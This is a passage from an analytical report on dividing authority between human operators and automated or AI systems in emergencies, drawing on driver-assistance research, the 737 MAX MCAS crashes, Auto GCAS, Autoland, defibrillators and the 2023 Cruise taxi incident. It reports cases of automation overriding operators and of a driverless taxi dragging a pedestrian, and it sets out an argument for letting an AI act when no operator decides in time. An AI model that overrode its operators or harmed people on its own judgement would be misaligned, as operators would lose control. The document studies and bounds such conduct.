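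The experiment tested a narrow task in a laboratory. The blocks always came in the same order, so tiredness or practice may have affected the results. In the last block, the researchers also paired each sound with a picture from a different recording as an extra clue that something was wrong, but this may have confused participants instead. Participants could replay every recording as often as they liked. An operator with 90 seconds would have less opportunity to check, so she is unlikely to do better without other help. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the AI should display its uncertainty, and that hospitals and developers should track its errors across many patients, because a decline is easier to see there than at a single bedside. The developer of a grid AI could likewise compare its forecasts with measured power flows and warn operators of any decline before the next storm.

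Other medical research finds that clinicians can rely on AI too much or too little. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, found ten that described clinicians relying too much on AI or looking for evidence that confirmed its advice. It also found that some clinicians dismissed alerts, and some lost trust after seeing the AI make a mistake, even though its performance was still within the expected range.

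Doctors may also have a legal reason not to override an AI. Bettelheim (2026) reports in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* that researchers have found doctors who disagree with an AI could be more likely to lose a malpractice suit. If so, a doctor who is unsure has reason to accept the AI's recommendation, because a mistake made by following it is easier to defend than one made by rejecting it. A hospital that wants its doctors to catch the AI's mistakes should therefore judge an override by what the doctor knew at the time, and review accepted recommendations that turned out wrong just as carefully.

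## Machine override: when the AI resists or blocks the operator

Designers can also build a machine that resists or blocks the operator's commands. At Three Mile Island, a system that stopped the operators from throttling the emergency pumps would probably have saved the core. In the control room, a system that stopped the operator from sparing the district could kill a hospital patient. Whether a machine override helps depends on how reliably the machine can tell that the operator is wrong, which is easier for some errors than for others.

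Inagaki (2011), in *To What Extent May Assistance Systems Correct and Prevent ‘Erroneous’ Behaviour*, divides drivers' errors into omissions, such as failing to brake when the car ahead stops, and commissions, such as steering into an occupied lane. The car can respond in four ways.

| Response | What the car does | Whose command takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Warn | Sounds an alarm | The driver's |
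| Act | Brakes when the driver has not | The car's |
| Resist | Stiffens the steering wheel, but still turns if the driver pushes harder | The driver's, with more effort |
| Block | Ignores the steering wheel and stays in its lane | The car's |

A warning can address either an operator's failure to act or a wrong action. The system can also act to make up for an omission, or try to prevent a wrong action by resisting the operator's command (soft protection) or blocking it (hard protection). A car that brakes for a distracted driver does not override a command unless the driver is pressing the accelerator, which may be why people object to it less.

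### Automatic braking

Inagaki and Sheridan (2012) use probability theory in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems* to argue that a machine sometimes needs to take authority from a person. In their notation, U means the traffic situation is actually unsafe and S that it is safe. A means the driver is taking the action in question, and NA that the driver is not. Quotation marks indicate what the computer has concluded. P("U"|U) is therefore the probability that the computer recognises an unsafe situation, and P("U"|S) is the probability that it mistakes a safe situation for an unsafe one.

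In the braking case, the car ahead slows sharply. The computer first assesses the traffic and, if it finds "U", checks whether the driver is braking. It intervenes if it also finds "NA". When the situation really is unsafe and the driver really is not braking, the probability of preventing an accident is

Warning: P("U"|U) × P("NA"|NA) × P(IA|warning)

Automatic braking: P("U"|U) × P("NA"|NA)

In IA, the driver initiates the action, here by braking in response to the warning. If the computer recognises 98% of unsafe situations and 99% of failures to brake, and half of warned drivers respond properly, a warning prevents 49% of accidents and automatic braking prevents 97%. Automatic braking can never prevent a smaller share of accidents than the warning, because both require the computer to recognise the unsafe situation and the failure to brake, and the warning also requires the driver to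 respond properly.

The computer can also intervene when it should not. With probability P("U"|U) × P("NA"|A), it fails to detect that the driver is already braking in an unsafe situation. This is rare because a car can easily detect its own brake pedal, and the car only brakes somewhat harder than the driver expected. With probability P("U"|S) × P("NA"|NA), it intervenes in safe traffic. A needless warning annoys the driver, but needless emergency braking may cause a rear-end collision. The computer could reduce these errors by waiting for more information, but waiting harms warnings most because it leaves the driver less time to respond.

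Inagaki (2005), in *Design of Human Interactions with Smart Machines*, analyses who should decide what to do when an engine fails during take-off. Pilots should abort the take-off below a critical speed called V1 and continue once they have reached it. Inagaki gives the decision to the pilot when the aircraft is far below V1, and to the computer when the aircraft has almost reached V1 and the pilot may hesitate over whether the engine has really failed. In between, the better choice depends on the situation. Whether the pilot should have final authority can therefore change within a few seconds.

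### The lane change

To catch an unsafe lane change, the computer works in the opposite order. It first infers whether the driver is about to change lanes, for example from more frequent glances at the side mirror. It then checks whether a faster car is approaching in the next lane. It intervenes if it finds both "A" and "U". When the driver really is about to make an unsafe change, the probability of preventing an accident is

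Blocking: P("A"|A) × P("U"|U)

Resisting: P("A"|A) × P("U"|U) × P(BO|soft protection)

Warning: P("A"|A) × P("U"|U) × P(BO|warning)

BO means the driver breaks off the manoeuvre. If the change is actually safe, all three methods have the same probability of intervening wrongly, P("A"|A) × P("U"|S).

Suppose the computer detects 95% of intended lane changes and 98% of unsafe situations. Blocking the lane change then prevents 93% of accidents (0.95 × 0.98). Soft protection, which stiffens the wheel, prevents 65% if 70% of drivers respond by abandoning the lane change. A warning alarm prevents 47% if half of them do.

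These figures favour blocking, but they cover only the unsafe changes. Suppose 1 attempted change in 1,000 is unsafe and the computer raises a false alarm in 2% of safe situations. Out of 100,000 attempts, 100 are unsafe and 99,900 are safe.

| Response | Accidents prevented | Wrong interventions | Effect of a wrong intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warn | 47 | about 1,900 | The driver hears a false alarm |
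| Resist | 65 | about 1,900 | The driver has to push harder |
| Block | 93 | about 1,900 | The driver cannot change lanes |

There are about 20 wrong blocks for each correct one. Someone who changes lanes 20 times a day would get a wrong block every two or three days and a correct one about every eight weeks. For correct blocks to be as common as wrong ones, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 2% to about 0.1%.

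Inagaki and Sheridan give reasons to expect that false alarms will be hard to reduce. Engineers tend to accept more false alarms to miss fewer real dangers. Drivers also differ in skill and in how large a gap they consider safe, so no single threshold suits everyone. The computer must also infer the driver's intention before the car begins to change lanes. Some wrong inferences are harmless, because a driver who is not turning the wheel will not notice that the car has stiffened or disconnected it.

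### Costs and shared faults

The formulas count errors but ignore how serious each one is. In the example, blocking prevents 28 more accidents than soft protection, but it also stops 1,900 drivers from making a safe lane change. Most of them just stay behind a slow lorry for a while. If one wrong block in 68 caused an equally serious accident that soft protection would have let the driver avoid, blocking would lose its advantage.

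A block can also do harm when the computer is right about the traffic. Inagaki (2018), in *機械はヒューマンエラー事故を防止できる？* ("Can machines prevent accidents caused by human error?"), describes a driver behind a petrol tanker that brakes too suddenly for the car to stop in time. The driver swerves towards the next lane, where another car is approaching. A car with hard protection continues straight towards the tanker while the startled driver turns the wheel further. With soft protection, the driver can force the wheel round and risk a smaller collision with the other car. The formulas would count this block as a success, because the lane change was unsafe and they have no term for the danger of staying in the lane.

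Inagaki and Sheridan also assume that the computer's two checks fail independently, which lets them multiply the probabilities. This hardly affects the number of accidents prevented. A computer that is right 95% of the time on one check and 98% on the other will be right on both between 93% and 95% of the time, no matter how the failures are related. The assumption matters much more for interventions in which both checks are wrong, when the driver isn't changing lanes and the next lane is clear. If each check is wrong 2% of the time, both will be wrong in 1 case in 2,500 if the errors are independent, but a fault that upsets both checks at once could raise that to 1 in 50.

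The probability that a driver obeys is unlikely to stay fixed either. After twenty false alarms, fewer drivers will take the next one seriously, so warnings and soft protection should become less effective with use. Blocking works without the driver's cooperation, but twenty wrong blocks would give drivers a strong reason to switch the system off.

### Drivers in the simulator

*Support by Warning or by Action* (Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai, 2007) compared warnings, automatic action and no help in a driving simulator. Both kinds of help prevented accidents, and drivers accepted automatic action as long as it could not surprise them. The same researchers tested soft protection in *Driver Support Functions under Resource-Limited Situations* (2008). Warnings sometimes failed, and drivers who were unsure of the situation could undermine soft protection by reasoning wrongly about it.

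Inagaki and Sheridan report that drivers in these experiments readily accepted automatic braking but did not fully accept being blocked from changing lanes, even though blocking prevented accidents better than warnings did. They conjecture that people will accept a machine that does what they have failed to do, but are reluctant to accept one that forbids what they want to do. They propose letting the driver take authority back from the machine. Soft protection already allows this, and they suggest that a similar arrangement could help when a car brakes without good reason. The computer in these experiments made no errors, so drivers might like blocking even less on real roads, where it could block them wrongly.

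The evidence on acceptance is mixed, however. Itoh and Inagaki (2012), in *Design of a Steering Protection System for Collision Avoidance in Lane-change*, found that drivers considered hard protection as acceptable as soft protection or a warning, and that hard protection prevented more collisions than soft protection. The hazard in that experiment was a car in the driver's blind spot, and people may object less to being stopped when they could not have seen the danger.

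Muslim and Itoh, in *Design and Evaluation of Adaptive Collision Avoidance Systems*, describe experiments that show how well blocking can work and how it fails. In one, 40 drivers each faced four dangerous lane changes, and the systems could detect every hazard. Drivers had 27 collisions in 40 attempts without help, 10 with a wheel that resisted them, and none with a system that took over the steering.

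An earlier experiment included hazards that the systems could not detect. In one scenario, the driver or the system broke off a lane change because of a car in the blind spot, and the vehicle ahead then stopped suddenly. Drivers with the blocking system had 43 collisions in 96 attempts, against 39 in 96 for drivers with the resisting wheel. The difference is small, but blocking no longer had its large advantage. The drivers assumed that the systems were completely reliable, and some probably relied on them to handle hazards they were not designed for.

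Muslim and Itoh then combined the two methods in an adaptive system. It blocked the driver only when the other car was in the blind spot, and otherwise stiffened the wheel by an amount that depended on that car's position. There were 5 collisions in 40 attempts, which was worse than with always blocking, but drivers trusted the adaptive system more. This seems a reasonable way to divide authority, because the system overrides drivers only when they cannot see the hazard. In another experiment, 42 drivers used the system over a month. Collisions fell from 77 in 168 attempts without the system to 26 on the first day with it, and to 8 and then 0 as training continued. Some of that improvement may reflect practice with the same kinds of hazard.

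There is also evidence that drivers who keep control stay more alert. In *Sharing of control for avoiding collisions*, Muslim and Itoh found that drivers reacted earlier and made fewer errors when the wheel resisted their steering than when the system could cancel it.

Japanese regulators had a related worry that drivers would stop paying attention if automatic braking always saved them. According to Inagaki's 2011 paper, this is why carmakers in Japan then presented such systems as a way to reduce crash damage rather than avoid crashes. Inagaki doubted that drivers would rely on them so heavily. Emergency braking lasts a few seconds, so a driver gains almost nothing by leaving it to the car, whereas cruise control frees attention for long stretches of driving. New cars in the European Union must now have automatic emergency braking.

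### Flight limits on Airbus and Boeing aircraft

Muslim and Itoh (2021) point out in *Long-Term Evaluation of Drivers’ Behavioral Adaptation to an Adaptive Collision Avoidance System* that hard and soft protection came to cars from aviation. The two largest airliner makers chose different kinds of protection.

On Airbus aircraft since the A320, computers translate the pilot's sidestick movements into movements of the control surfaces. In normal operation they will not bank the aircraft beyond 67 degrees or raise its nose beyond 30 degrees, however far the pilot moves the stick. They also keep the wing below the angle at which it would stall (lose much of its lift) and, with the flaps retracted, limit the load to 2.5 times normal gravity. On the Boeing 777, which also has electronic controls, the control wheel pushes back when the bank exceeds about 35 degrees, but a pilot who pushes harder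 can bank further. The control column likewise becomes heavier as the aircraft slows towards a stall.

Hard limits are most useful when a pilot must avoid danger suddenly. A pilot who sees a mountain ahead can pull the stick all the way back and get nearly the steepest climb the wing allows, without having to sense how close the aircraft is to stalling. With soft limits, the pilot has to judge how far to pull while under great stress. The case for soft limits is that designers can't foresee every emergency, and that damaging an aircraft is better than crashing it.

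Both sides can cite a 1985 incident that Inagaki recounts in the 2005 paper. An engine failed on a Boeing 747 at 41,000 feet, and the autopilot compensated without making clear to the crew how much it was correcting. When the captain disconnected it, the aircraft rolled over and dived. The captain recovered at 9,500 feet, putting about five times normal gravity on the aircraft. The aircraft held together, although this was twice the load that airliners normally have to withstand. A hard limit of 2.5 times normal gravity might have left too little height to pull out, but a hard limit on bank angle might have prevented the dive.

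Hard limits also depend on the data they use. In November 2014 an Airbus A321 flying from Bilbao to Munich lowered its nose and lost about 4,000 feet while the crew pulled back on the stick. The aircraft had three sensors for its angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. Two had frozen in similar positions, so the computers accepted their readings and rejected those of the third, which were correct. The crew recovered by switching off part of the air data system, which made the computers stop enforcing the limit. The crew could therefore disable even this hard limit, but they needed time and technical knowledge to work out how.

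Comparing the accident records of the two companies would not settle which approach is safer, because their aircraft differ in too many other ways.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 is an older design without the 777's system of soft limits. For its latest version, the 737 MAX, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). According to Creedy (2019), in *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*, MCAS was meant to make the MAX handle like earlier 737s when the nose pointed too high. It lowered the nose by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Pilots mainly raise and lower the nose with the elevator, a hinged surface on the stabiliser that they move with the control column. They can also adjust the stabiliser with electric trim switches.

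On 29 October 2018 Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157. In both cases a faulty angle-of-attack sensor had made MCAS react to a danger that did not exist. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded the aircraft and spent more than 22 months reviewing changes to it. The FAA (2020) identified three faults in how MCAS used its authority.

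| Original design | Consequence | Change |
|---|---|---|
| MCAS relied on one angle-of-attack sensor | One bad reading could activate it | It uses both sensors |
| Releasing the trim switch reset MCAS, which acted again five seconds later if the reading was still high | Every correction by the pilot led to another nose-down command | It acts once, and again only after the angle has returned to a low value |
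| Each command moved the stabiliser by a fixed amount, whatever its position | Repeated commands tilted it too far for the elevator to counteract | It stops while the elevator can still control the aircraft |

Unlike an Airbus limit, MCAS did not block the pilots. They could reverse each command with the trim switches, as the Lion Air crew did more than 20 times, or disable the electric trim with two cutout switches. The crews therefore had an operator override throughout, and by regulation the captain had final authority. They lost effective control because each correction helped for only a few seconds.

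The lane-change formulas do not describe this failure well because they use a false-alarm rate averaged over many separate occasions. The MCAS errors came one after another in the same aircraft, and as long as the sensor stayed wrong, the probability of another false alarm was close to one. A system can therefore have a low false-alarm rate across a whole fleet and still override the same crew every few seconds.

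The Lion Air pilots also had to work out what was happening without knowing that MCAS existed. A US congressional investigation accused Boeing of "concealing the very existence of MCAS from 737 MAX pilots", according to Insurance Journal's *House Report Slams FAA, Boeing for ‘Horrific Culmination’ of Failures* (2020). A message meant to tell crews when the two sensors disagreed worked only if the airline had bought an optional display. In findings reproduced by AirInsight, the Indonesian investigators said that nothing in the cockpit immediately linked the nose-down movement to the runaway stabiliser procedure. They considered it inappropriate to have assumed that trained crews would carry out that procedure from memory.

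Pilots also had little time to respond. Courthouse News reports that federal guidelines assumed pilots would respond to such a failure within four seconds, while Boeing had internal simulator data in which the response took more than ten. If a pilot had corrected the first command and then paused for ten seconds to think, the next command would have come halfway through the pause.

The strongest argument for Boeing is that another crew had coped. On the same Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, the pilots noticed the stabiliser moving, used the cutout switches and continued by turning the trim wheel by hand. Creedy reports that the investigators also found errors by the accident crew and the airline's maintenance staff, and the FAA notes that a repair shop had miscalibrated the replacement sensor. But in the nuclear regulators' terms, the earlier crew had shown that the response was feasible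 without showing that it was reliable.

The Ethiopian accident weakens Boeing's argument further. Nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA had ordered crews to use a revised procedure for a runaway stabiliser. The Ethiopian crew used the cutout switches, but by then the aircraft was flying so fast that they could not turn the trim wheel by hand. They apparently switched the electric trim back on, and MCAS lowered the nose again. SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019* records four MCAS activations.

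A similar struggle had occurred in aviation in 1994, when the pilot of an Airbus A300-600R approaching Nagoya accidentally selected the mode for abandoning a landing, then tried to land anyway. As Inagaki's 2005 paper explains, the autopilot treated the pilot's push on the controls as a disturbance and moved the stabiliser to cancel it out. The pilot pushed harder. Each was correcting what looked like an error by the other, with no way to yield control, and eventually the aircraft stalled and crashed.

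The 737 MAX accidents are the main case against machine override, but they do not show that every machine override is wrong. The FAA allowed MCAS to stay on the aircraft with two sensors, a single activation and a limit on its power, and Boeing says pilots can now always override it with the control column. The FAA also required that safe flight after a foreseeable stabiliser failure no longer depend on how quickly the crew carries out a procedure, which is a better rule than asking pilots to be faster. However, official approval does not guarantee safety. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the committee's Democratic staff, notes that both Boeing and the FAA had suggested that the original certification complied with the regulations.

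### When blocking an operator is defensible

Blocking is easiest to defend when no sensible operator would want the action. Inagaki's 2018 article gives the example of a driver in a car park who means to brake but stamps on the accelerator. This slip is unintended, so a car that blocks the acceleration and brakes instead is doing what the driver wants. An unsafe lane change is more likely to be a mistake, an intended action based on a wrong belief. The car usually cannot determine whether the driver has overlooked the approaching vehicle, thinks it is far enough away or is avoiding a tanker. Inagaki therefore recommends soft protection for lane changes, which drivers can override by force, and accepts that some will do so and crash.

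The same reasoning can justify correcting an operator's settings. In 1995 the crew of a Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia, responded to a ground proximity warning with full thrust, but forgot that they had extended the speed brakes, panels that slow the aircraft. The plane hit a mountain. Inagaki argues that software should have retracted the brakes, since it is almost impossible to imagine a pilot wanting full thrust and speed brakes at once. A grid company could likewise block a command to energise a line on which a repair crew is working, because an operator who gives that command has almost certainly selected the wrong line.

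The evidence for a block should come from at least two sources that cannot fail in the same way. If the sources disagree, the machine should normally warn the operator but not block the command. Engineers also have to estimate how many wrong blocks to expect for each correct one and how much harm the wrong ones will do, including in cases where the blocked action was the only escape.

A machine that can override its operator also needs limits. It should not be able to repeat a contested command indefinitely, or leave the operator too little control to recover from the machine's errors. Operators must know that the override function exists, and should practise recognising it and switching it off. For urgent cases, Inagaki proposes a "level 6.5" on Sheridan's scale of automation, at which the machine announces an action and immediately carries it out. The operator has no time to veto the action,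 but does not have to work out why the controls have stopped responding.

Whether the operator also needs a way to override the block depends mainly on how much time she has. If she has thirty seconds, a second command to override the block takes little of that time and protects her if the machine is wrong. If the harm will occur within one second, she has no time to use an override, so the designer has to choose between a block that is reliable enough without one and no block at all. Some military aircraft, for example, act within such limits by pulling up automatically when the pilot does not respond to a ground warning.

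By these tests, the AI in the control room should not block the operator's command to shift generation instead of cutting off the district. The command is not an obvious slip, the operator may know something about the hospital that the AI does not, and wrongly blocking her could be fatal. The AI could still resist by showing her that the line will disconnect 20 seconds before the extra generation takes effect and asking her to confirm. This would take a few of her 90 seconds, so the company should reserve it for commands that the AI expects to fail.

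## Acting when the operator has not decided

In many emergencies, the deadline passes before the operator has approved or rejected an action, so the system has no command to follow or block. Its designers have to choose beforehand what it does in that case.

### What silence can mean

Suppose the AI proposes cutting off the district, and 40 seconds later the operator has not answered. The system's log does not show why. She may agree and see no need to say so, she may have left her desk or fainted, or she may be busy with six other alarms. She may also be waiting on purpose, because a colleague has just told her that a power station will change its output within the minute.

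Judging by the response times in the earlier example, silence seldom means consent. With a median of 60 seconds and a log standard deviation of 0.5, only 21% of operators have decided within 40 seconds. Suppose that 85% would eventually accept the blackout, 15% would object, and both groups take equally long to decide. Out of 1,000 operators, about 31 object within 40 seconds and 969 stay silent. Only about 177 of the silent operators, or 18%, have decided to accept. The rest are undecided, and about 120 of them will later object.

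Designers can make an operator's silence easier to interpret by adding a button for "seen" and another for "wait". Pressing one takes a second and distinguishes an operator who is thinking from one who has fainted.

Sometimes the reason for an operator's silence makes no difference. No pilot wants to fly into a hillside, so an automatic system can pull the aircraft up whether the pilot is unconscious, distracted or busy. The reason does matter in a control room, where a silent operator may have fainted or may be waiting on purpose because they object to the blackout the system would impose.

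### Default actions and fallback states

If the operator does not decide, the system can do nothing, carry out the AI's plan, or go to a fallback state, which is a lower-risk condition it can reach by itself.

| Default action | In the control room | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | The district stays connected | The line disconnects and others follow |
| Carry out the AI's plan | The district loses power | The hospital has no backup generator |
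| Go to a fallback state | Factories that have agreed to it by contract lose power | The line may still carry too much current |

The fallback looks best here, because the factories accepted the risk in return for cheaper electricity and an interruption is unlikely to kill anyone. Even if it removes only part of the overload, the line heats more slowly and the operator has more time to decide about the rest. But this option is available only if somebody negotiated the contracts before the storm.

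### Approval and veto

A system that needs the operator's approval and one that lets her veto its plan differ only when she does not answer in time. Let s be the share of cases she answers in time, V the average value of those cases, and E the average value of carrying out the AI's plan in the rest. Doing nothing has a value of 0.

Approval: sV

Veto: sV + (1 − s)E

The veto arrangement is therefore better exactly when E is positive. In the earlier example, V was 5.9. A blackout was worth +10 if right and −30 if wrong, and the AI was right 80% of the time, so E is 2. If 79% of operators answer in time, approval is worth 4.7 and a veto is worth 5.1.

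This small advantage depends on the AI being as accurate when operators are silent as it is otherwise, which is doubtful. Operators respond more slowly to confusing alarms, which tend to come from rare situations where learned models also do worse. The two arrangements break even if the AI is right in 75% of the silent cases. At 70%, E falls to −2 and approval becomes the better arrangement. A company choosing between them should therefore measure the AI's accuracy separately for rehearsals in which operators ran out of time.

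The length of the veto window matters too. If cutting off the district takes ten seconds to relieve the line, the AI can wait until second 80. By then 72% of the operators who would object have done so, compared with 21% at second 40. Acting earlier helps only if the line might fail sooner than expected.

Some veto windows are too short for anyone to use. RAPS's *Artificial Intelligence*, a textbook chapter on medical devices, has a category called "no control" for devices whose users cannot intervene in time. A system that gives its operator two seconds to veto a blackout would belong in that category, even if its manual described it differently.

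### The argument for letting the AI act

The case for acting without a decision has five premises:

1. Serious harm is imminent.
2. No person can decide in time.
3. The AI is reliable in this class of case.
4. The action is limited or reversible.
5. An accountable person authorised it in advance.
6. So the AI may act.

Imminent harm is a reason for the system to act at the last moment when acting can still help, because until then the operator may still respond or the danger may pass. In *AI Challenges in Emergency Control Design*, Harel defines an emergency partly by a critically short time to the accident, and would let automation override people only when preventing an accident requires immediate action. The system must also judge correctly how imminent the harm is, usually with the same sensors it uses to choose the remedy.

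The claim that no person can decide in time is often exaggerated. In the control room, 72% of operators can decide within 80 seconds, and the AI cannot identify the other 28% until the time is up. This supports having the AI take a default action if the operator has not decided when the 80 seconds end, but not bypassing the operator from the start. A company can also leave operators unable to decide in time by cutting staff or buying a poor alarm system. The AI may still be right to act on the night of the storm, but the company should be held responsible for making that necessary.

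Reliability is hard to prove for rare events. If an AI makes no errors in n independent test cases, its true error rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Showing an error rate below 1 in 100 therefore takes about 300 error-free cases, and below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000. No grid experiences that many comparable storms, so most of the cases have to be simulated. Sharma and Pursiainen warn that when a system has no adequate rules for a situation, it may fail to act, repeat an earlier response or behave erratically. The system should therefore have permission to act only within a class of cases it can recognise.

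Limiting what the system can do and keeping its actions reversible reduces the harm from the remaining errors, although a blackout that most homes can recover from may permanently harm a patient on a ventilator.

Advance authorisation means little unless the person who gives it knows what it covers. A manager can sensibly allow the AI to cut up to 50 megawatts from a list of districts when a line exceeds a stated load and no operator has answered. Allowing "whatever is necessary to protect the grid" leaves every difficult choice to the AI. Authorisation also goes out of date, and somebody should have taken the district off the list when the hospital's generator went in for repair.

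Even if all five premises hold, the conclusion does not quite follow, because the AI's plan has to be better than the best available fallback, which may be something other than doing nothing.

### Ground-collision avoidance

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on US fighter aircraft fits the argument unusually well. It compares the aircraft's position and motion with a stored map of the terrain, and continually calculates the path of an escape manoeuvre in which the aircraft rolls upright and pulls up hard. It acts only when that path is about to stop clearing the ground by a safe margin, which is later than a pilot would normally choose to pull up. Its developers ranked doing no harm first, staying out of the pilot's way second and preventing collisions third.

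The system runs in the background and, as Defence Blog explains, needs no action from a pilot who is distracted, overloaded or unconscious. A pilot can cancel the manoeuvre with a switch on the control stick. *Auto-GCAS Saves Unconscious F-16 Pilot* (Jackman, 2016) describes a cockpit video of one such rescue, reportedly the fourth confirmed "save".

The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. EurAsian Times' *F-22 ‘Disaster Averted’* gives a higher count of 12 F-16s and three F-22s, including one whose pilot was disoriented over Alaska in June 2020. Whether an aircraft would otherwise have crashed is always a judgement, but the judgement is fairly safe here because the system acts when the pilot has so little time left to recover unaided.

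The laboratory also attributes 75% of F-16 deaths to flying a working aircraft into the ground, and estimates that the system can prevent 98% of such accidents. If both figures are right, the system could prevent about 74% of all F-16 deaths. The 98% estimate comes from an organisation that helped to develop the system.

Auto GCAS has several advantages that control-room systems lack. The ground does not move, engineers know precisely how an F-16 climbs, and a needless pull-up over empty terrain usually wastes a few seconds of a training flight. Most importantly, the engineers know that the pilot wants to avoid hitting the ground.

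### Emergency landing

An automatic landing system needs to know more about the pilot. Garmin, an avionics company, introduced its Autoland system for small aircraft in 2019. It chooses an airport, flies there, lands and stops. According to FAA's *Emergency Autoland Overview*, there are three ways to activate such a system:

- A pilot in distress or a passenger presses a button.
- The system senses erratic flying, steadies the aircraft and checks whether the pilot responds. It takes over if there is no input.
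- A separate emergency mode brings the aircraft down after a loss of cabin pressure. The system then checks for a response and takes over if there is none.

Asking the pilot to respond is a sensible way to deal with silence, since a healthy pilot can answer in a moment. Once active, the system broadcasts a distress call and pauses for 25 seconds so that air traffic controllers can move other aircraft. It then announces "pilot incapacitation", the airport and the expected landing time.

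Garmin Autoland was first used in a real emergency on 20 December 2025, when a Beechcraft King Air B200 lost cabin pressure after leaving Aspen, Colorado. AVweb's *Garmin Autoland Activation Was Crew Decision* reports that the failure occurred at 23,000 feet and that the aircraft landed near Denver without injuries. AIN's *Garmin Autoland Logs First In-service Activation* (2025) adds that the two pilots, the only people on board, were not incapacitated. They had put on oxygen masks and were watching. According to a later AIN account (2026), they let the system finish the flight because they were flying on instruments, over mountains and in icing.

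So the pilots were waiting on purpose, while everyone received automatic messages that the pilots were incapacitated. The mistake did little harm, because controllers would have cleared the runway anyway. The same mistake could matter in another emergency, for example if controllers stopped trying to reach a crew who had useful information. With a button that meant "conscious, please continue", the pilots could have corrected it.

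One successful landing is compatible with almost any failure rate, although AIN notes that many people read this one as validation of the technology. The evidence for reliability must come mainly from the flight tests behind certification. Those tests have satisfied the regulator for a growing number of aircraft, including the HondaJet Elite II, which in February 2026 became the first twin-engine jet approved for the system.

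### Implanted defibrillators

An implanted defibrillator acts for a patient who usually cannot make a decision. Ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm in which the heart stops pumping, causes unconsciousness within seconds, and the chance of survival falls by roughly a tenth with each minute of delay. The device measures the heart's rhythm through a wire. If the heart beats above a set rate for a set time, the device may first try to restore a normal rhythm with rapid pacing pulses. If pacing is unsuitable or fails, it delivers a shock.

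The MADIT-II trial, which Arthur Moss and colleagues published in 2002, tested implanted defibrillators in 1,232 patients whose hearts had been weakened by a heart attack. Over an average of 20 months, 14.2% of those with a defibrillator died, compared with 19.8% of those without one. Doctors choose the settings, and the patient consents before the operation. The patient can later ask to have the shocks turned off, as some do near the end of life. With most models, medical staff can also suspend the shocks temporarily by holding a magnet over the device.

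The devices also treat rhythms that are fast but harmless, and an unnecessary shock is painful and frightening. A second trial, MADIT-RIT (Moss et al., 2012), compared three ways of programming the device in 1,500 patients. The conventional setting treated rhythms of 170 beats a minute or more after 2.5 seconds. One alternative treated only rhythms of 200 or more, and the other waited 60 seconds before treating those between 170 and 199. Inappropriate treatment occurred in 20% of patients with the conventional setting, 4% with the first alternative and 5% with the second.

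The death rate also fell, from 6.6% with the conventional setting to 3.2% with the higher threshold. The rate was 4.3% with the delayed setting, but the difference from the conventional setting could be due to chance. Many fast rhythms stop by themselves, so the conventional devices had been treating some that would have stopped without treatment. This is good evidence for interpreting "imminent" strictly, although it comes from patients who had not yet had a dangerous rhythm and may not apply to those who had.

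### The Cruise accident

A fallback can do harm when the system assesses its situation incorrectly. On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped with her underneath. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour. She survived with serious injuries.

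Pulling over is normally a good default because a car stopped in a traffic lane may cause another collision. But the taxi's software had misclassified the impact as a side collision and did not recognise that a person was under the car. Exponent, an engineering firm that investigated for Cruise, concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

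Even a small chance that someone was underneath should have kept the taxi still, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose that staying in the lane carries a 1 in 10,000 risk of a fatal collision, and that moving off kills a person underneath half the time. Moving is then safer only if the chance that someone is underneath is below 1 in 5,000. Just after a collision near a pedestrian, that chance is far higher.

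In November 2023 Cruise recalled 950 vehicles and changed their software so that they would stay put after such a collision. California had already suspended Cruise's permit for driverless operation, partly because the company had not been open with regulators about the dragging. A stationary taxi, however, may block an ambulance while it waits for remote staff.

### Processes with no safe stopped state

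A car can stop, but an aircraft in flight cannot, and a ventilator that stops may kill the patient. Automatic shutdown works well for reactors, but even they need cooling afterwards. An instruction to stop the AI in these processes is incomplete unless it also specifies what will take over the AI's work.

The simplest substitute is to hold the last good setting. A ventilator can keep delivering the previous volume of air while a nurse comes, but this works only while the patient's condition stays much the same. Another is to pass control to a simpler program that does less but that engineers can test thoroughly. A third is to act in smaller steps. The grid company, for example, could cut off the factories first and consider cutting off homes only if the line keeps heating. Each option gives up some performance to give a person more time.

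In some tasks, the system cannot give the operator more time to decide. RAPS gives the example of an eye surgery robot that uses machine learning. The surgeon's awareness and capacity to decide may be too limited to match the robot's speed and accuracy, so taking the surgeon out of the loop may be safer. Supervision then consists of continuous oversight and periodic review of results. This is reasonable if the robot outperforms surgeons, but a review after the operation protects only later patients, so the tests before the robot's first use have to be stricter.

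### Weapons and time-critical attacks

Weapons are the hardest case, because killing is irreversible and an enemy will try to deceive the system. Yet some attacks leave hardly any time to decide. A ship's radar 20 metres above the sea can first detect a missile flying 5 metres above the water when it is about 28 kilometres away. At 300 metres per second the missile arrives in about 90 seconds, and at three times that speed in about 30. The ship has to hit the missile before then, and may have to hit several.

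The US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) normally requires three senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before it enters service. It exempts operator-supervised weapons that defend against "time-critical or saturation attacks" (those that leave very little time or use many weapons at once). These weapons may protect staffed bases and vehicles or ships with people on board. A related exemption covers the defence of deployed remotely piloted or autonomous craft.

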